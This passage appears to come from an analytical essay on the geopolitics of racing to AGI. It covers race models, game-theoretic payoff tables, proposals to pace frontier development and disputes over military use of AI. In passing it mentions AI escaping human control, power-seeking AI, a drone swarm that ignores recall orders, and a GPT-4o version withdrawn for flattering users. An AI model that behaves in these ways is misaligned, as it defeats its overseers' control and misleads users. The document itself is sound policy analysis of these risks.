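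The arithmetic is right, but the plan works only if the lead isn't lost to theft, the leader uses it to make AI safe, and the rival doesn't attack first. Rendall and colleagues doubt the last two conditions. They say the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. They also think Aschenbrenner assumes that China would not start a preventive war, although he himself expects the incentives for a first strike to be tremendous at the beginning.

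The leader might also keep finding reasons not to pause. A general who has been told that an 18-month lead is decisive will be reluctant to give up six months of it for a problem nobody has seen yet. A government could make its promise to pause more believable by deciding in advance which test results would trigger a pause and letting outsiders see the results.

Aschenbrenner's argument is a stronger case for having a lead than for faster research. Better security against theft, which he also wants, would protect the lead without taking time from safety work. It may even be the easier way to gain six months.

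### The case against racing

*Against racing to AGI* argues that racing is a mistake even for a country that cares only about itself. It uses a simple picture of AI safety from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which developers can handle AI safely up to some level of ability. Safety research raises that level, while other research raises the ability of the AI they actually have. If tests show that the next model will exceed the safe level, developers need to be able to stop. A country that can't stop because a rival is close behind gains little from the tests. Similarly, an army gains little from learning that a swarm sometimes ignores recall orders if it will deploy the swarm anyway.

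The paper also questions how much the winner would gain. If AI advances through many levels, a country at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15, but perhaps not one at level 29. Two countries that stayed close throughout the race might take all its risks without either becoming dominant.

The paper revises a set of payoffs in three steps to show how these points change the choice. Higher numbers are better for the country making the choice.

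| | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma and the last is a stag hunt. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters. But even in the last row, a country that is sure its rival will race gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The paper takes no position on what a country should do in that case, but argues that no rival is certain to race and that racing makes the rival more likely to do the same.

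Much therefore depends on China. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues agreed with Ó hÉigeartaigh that China did not appear to be racing to superintelligence. They describe three dangers for the United States in provoking a race: it could lose, it could start a war, or people could lose control of the AI. They think the last could be the worst, because it would harm the winner too.

In a 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. That is a serious warning, but it isn't an estimate of how likely humans are to be defeated, since an AI could seek power and fail. A 2020 count found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If any one project could cause the disaster, everyone's safety may depend on the least careful one.

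Rendall and colleagues think countries can make AI safer without waiting for a treaty. A country that solved part of the alignment problem could publish the solution, and its rivals would have good reason to use it.

### A model of trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the trade between safety and speed into a mathematical model. Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. The model has five variables:

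- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and *μ*.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *μ* shows how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0.

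Suppose country A has a capability of 0.8, country B has 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If A chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score is 0.2. B can match that only by cutting its safety to 0.3, which would give it a 30 per cent chance of a success worth 1. If B lets A win, it has a 60 per cent chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options are worth 0.3 to B, so it has no reason to lower its safety level. If A were any more careful, B would gain by overtaking it. A therefore settles on 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent.

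If enmity is 1, B gets nothing from A's success and will give up all its precautions to win. A has to cut its safety to 0.3 to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster rises to 70 per cent.

When everyone knows everyone's capability, the winner's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Doubling the lead therefore helps as much as halving the enmity. Aschenbrenner wants a bigger lead, while his critics want less enmity. But if both countries work harder, the gap between them may not change. A robot army could also increase enmity, because losing to a country that has one would be more frightening.

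Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk over all the capabilities the teams might have. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

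More teams usually mean more danger. If nobody knows any team's capability, each team chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*) or 1, whichever is lower. A team with many rivals probably won't win, so it has less to lose by taking risks. But more teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With *μ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

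More surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to gamble. Without this information, it has to choose one level of safety that makes sense on average.

The percentages are not forecasts. The model leaves out war and assumes that cutting safety always increases speed, although accidents may also slow a careless army. It also doesn't cover enmity above 1, at which a government would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang on this danger, which they compare with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

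### Whether speed would make things clearer

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues for a faster and more open race. She assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away and expects governments to spend much of that time guessing what their rivals have. She argues that the same kind of uncertainty led the United States and the Soviet Union into repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962.

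She proposes that countries show one another their test results, the scale of their training and how much computing power they use. Once AGI arrived, governments could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or a sanction. They could run these simulations on separate systems with shared rules, so none would have to hand over secret software.

Brundage supports his warning about speed with evidence from AI companies. Two years before he wrote, they sometimes held back a finished model for many months. By 2025 they were typically giving outside testers a few days to a few weeks. He accepts that better testing methods explain part of the change. But if they explained all of it, he argues, companies would be fixing more known faults before release, and they weren't. OpenAI, for example, had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users.

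The two also have very different timetables. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If each year of uncertainty carried a 1 per cent chance of a major war, the risk over 20 years would be about 18 per cent, and halving the period would cut it to just under 10 per cent. If AGI were only two years away, halving the wait would cut the risk by only about one percentage point. Kreps's argument for speed is therefore much weaker if AGI is close, because the uncertain period will be short anyway.

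Kreps's argument for openness depends on how hostile the countries are, not on the date. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, two moderately hostile teams that know their own capabilities become safer when they also learn each other's, as the table shows. Between bitter enemies, openness can do harm. With enmity at 1 and *μ* at 2, it raises the chance of disaster from 33 to 42 per cent. Kreps admits that openness creates a prisoner's dilemma.

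On either view, her advice that militaries should test these systems early seems sensible, because officers who know how an AI system tends to fail are less likely to trust a bad recommendation in a crisis.

### Which estimate changes the answer

A rough calculation can show where people who favour racing and people who favour slowing down really disagree. The figures here are invented. Suppose a government counts permanent loss of control over AI as a loss of 100, and counts a major war or a rival's victory as 50 each. It estimates these chances:

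| | If it races | If it slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's victory | 20% | 35% |
| Major war | 10% | 8% |
| Loss of control | 20% | 10% |
| Expected loss | 35 | 31.5 |

Slowing down is slightly better. The next table changes one judgement at a time and leaves the rest alone.

| Changed judgement | Loss from racing | Loss from slowing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| War is 10% likely either way | 35 | 32.5 | Slow down |
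| Slowing cuts loss of control only to 15% | 35 | 36.5 | Race |
| Slowing raises the rival's chance to 45% | 35 | 36.5 | Race |
| Loss of control is unlikely (2% racing, 1% slowing) | 17 | 22.5 | Race |
| A rival's victory is as bad as loss of control | 45 | 49 | Race |
| The rival slows too, so its chance stays at 20% | 35 | 24 | Slow down |
| Good defences halve the harm from a rival's victory | 30 | 22.75 | Slow down |

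With these figures, the chance of war matters least, because slowing down would have to raise it above 15 per cent to change the answer. The balance between the safety a country gains by slowing down and the advantage it gives a rival matters most. Here, cutting the chance of losing control by one percentage point offsets a two-point rise in the chance that a rival wins.

Both of those estimates depend on what the rival does. If the rival keeps racing while the other country slows down, the rival is more likely to win, and its AI may still escape control and harm everyone. The country that slowed down would then lose more ground and gain less safety. *Against racing to AGI* gives no verdict on this case. If the rival can be persuaded to slow down too, slowing down is an easy choice.

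A country could continue AGI research and still keep AI away from its weapons, so a robot army can be judged separately from the research. Suppose the army would lower the chance of a rival's victory by five percentage points but raise the chance of losing control by three, because a misaligned AI would have more weapons to use. At the values above, the army would prevent an expected loss of 2.5 and add an expected loss of 3. Defensive interceptors might do better, since they can protect a country without giving an AI the means to occupy one.

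Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy would work mainly by reducing the harm from falling behind. A country that expected to survive a rival's AGI would have less reason to race toward its own or to attack the rival's. It also wouldn't need to know who was ahead. This makes the strategy attractive, but it assumes defenders can prepare for weapons nobody has yet designed. It is more convincing for known weaknesses, such as poorly protected power grids, than for a sudden technological surprise.

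### Proposals to pace AI development

On 30 November 2026, the leaders of two American AI companies published plans to develop AI more carefully. One of them, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make AI more capable. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A pause by one company does little to slow the whole field, though the six weeks may still help Anthropic improve its own security.

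In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose that companies act together, and call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before each increase in capability. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this would work like a minimum value for *s*, a team's safety level. If every team had to keep *s* at 0.8 or above, the chance of disaster could not exceed 20 per cent, however much the teams hated each other.

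The companies would need a shared way to measure capability. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*), which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

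Perplexity would be an especially poor guide to military strength. Software can fly a drone very well without being able to predict text, and perplexity doesn't measure how many drones a factory can make. Governments would also have to accept the limits for their own projects. OpenAI acknowledges that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems, and that stake would make a government reluctant to stop at an agreed limit.

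### Where developers draw the line

AI companies also affect the balance by deciding what armies may do with their models, and most have become more permissive. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024. Later that year, Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors. In February 2025, Google removed a promise not to develop AI for weapons.

Anthropic also accepted military work, but it would not allow the Pentagon to use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that it permit any lawful use, and Anthropic refused. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's models. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep its products out of military contracts. Anthropic challenged the label in court, and the Pentagon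 has been removing Claude.

Amodei did not reject autonomous weapons in principle, and said they might prove critical to national defence. He objected that current models were not reliable enough to run them, and offered to help improve their reliability. By Lacey's account, Claude was already speeding up the choice of targets for strikes on Iran. Anthropic objected to removing people from the final decision.

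The Pentagon's side also has a reasonable argument. Elected governments should decide how a country defends itself, and a commander can't rely on software whose supplier may object to its use during a war. But the supplier may know better than the customer where a model fails. If Amodei was right about reliability, the restriction protected American soldiers as well as everyone else.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time. It said its models would not direct autonomous weapons, but the contract language it published forbids this only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 doesn't generally require human control, the wording may rule out less than it appears to. The department could also loosen the restriction by changing its own policy. A separate condition requires OpenAI's models to run only in the cloud.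 This may be a firmer barrier for now, because a drone that has lost its radio link couldn't use them.

Competition makes it hard for any one company to keep its limits. Brundage noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. A company that refuses military work may only delay a weapon until the customer finds another supplier. A law requiring a set standard of reliability would apply to every supplier, so no company would lose a contract by insisting on it.
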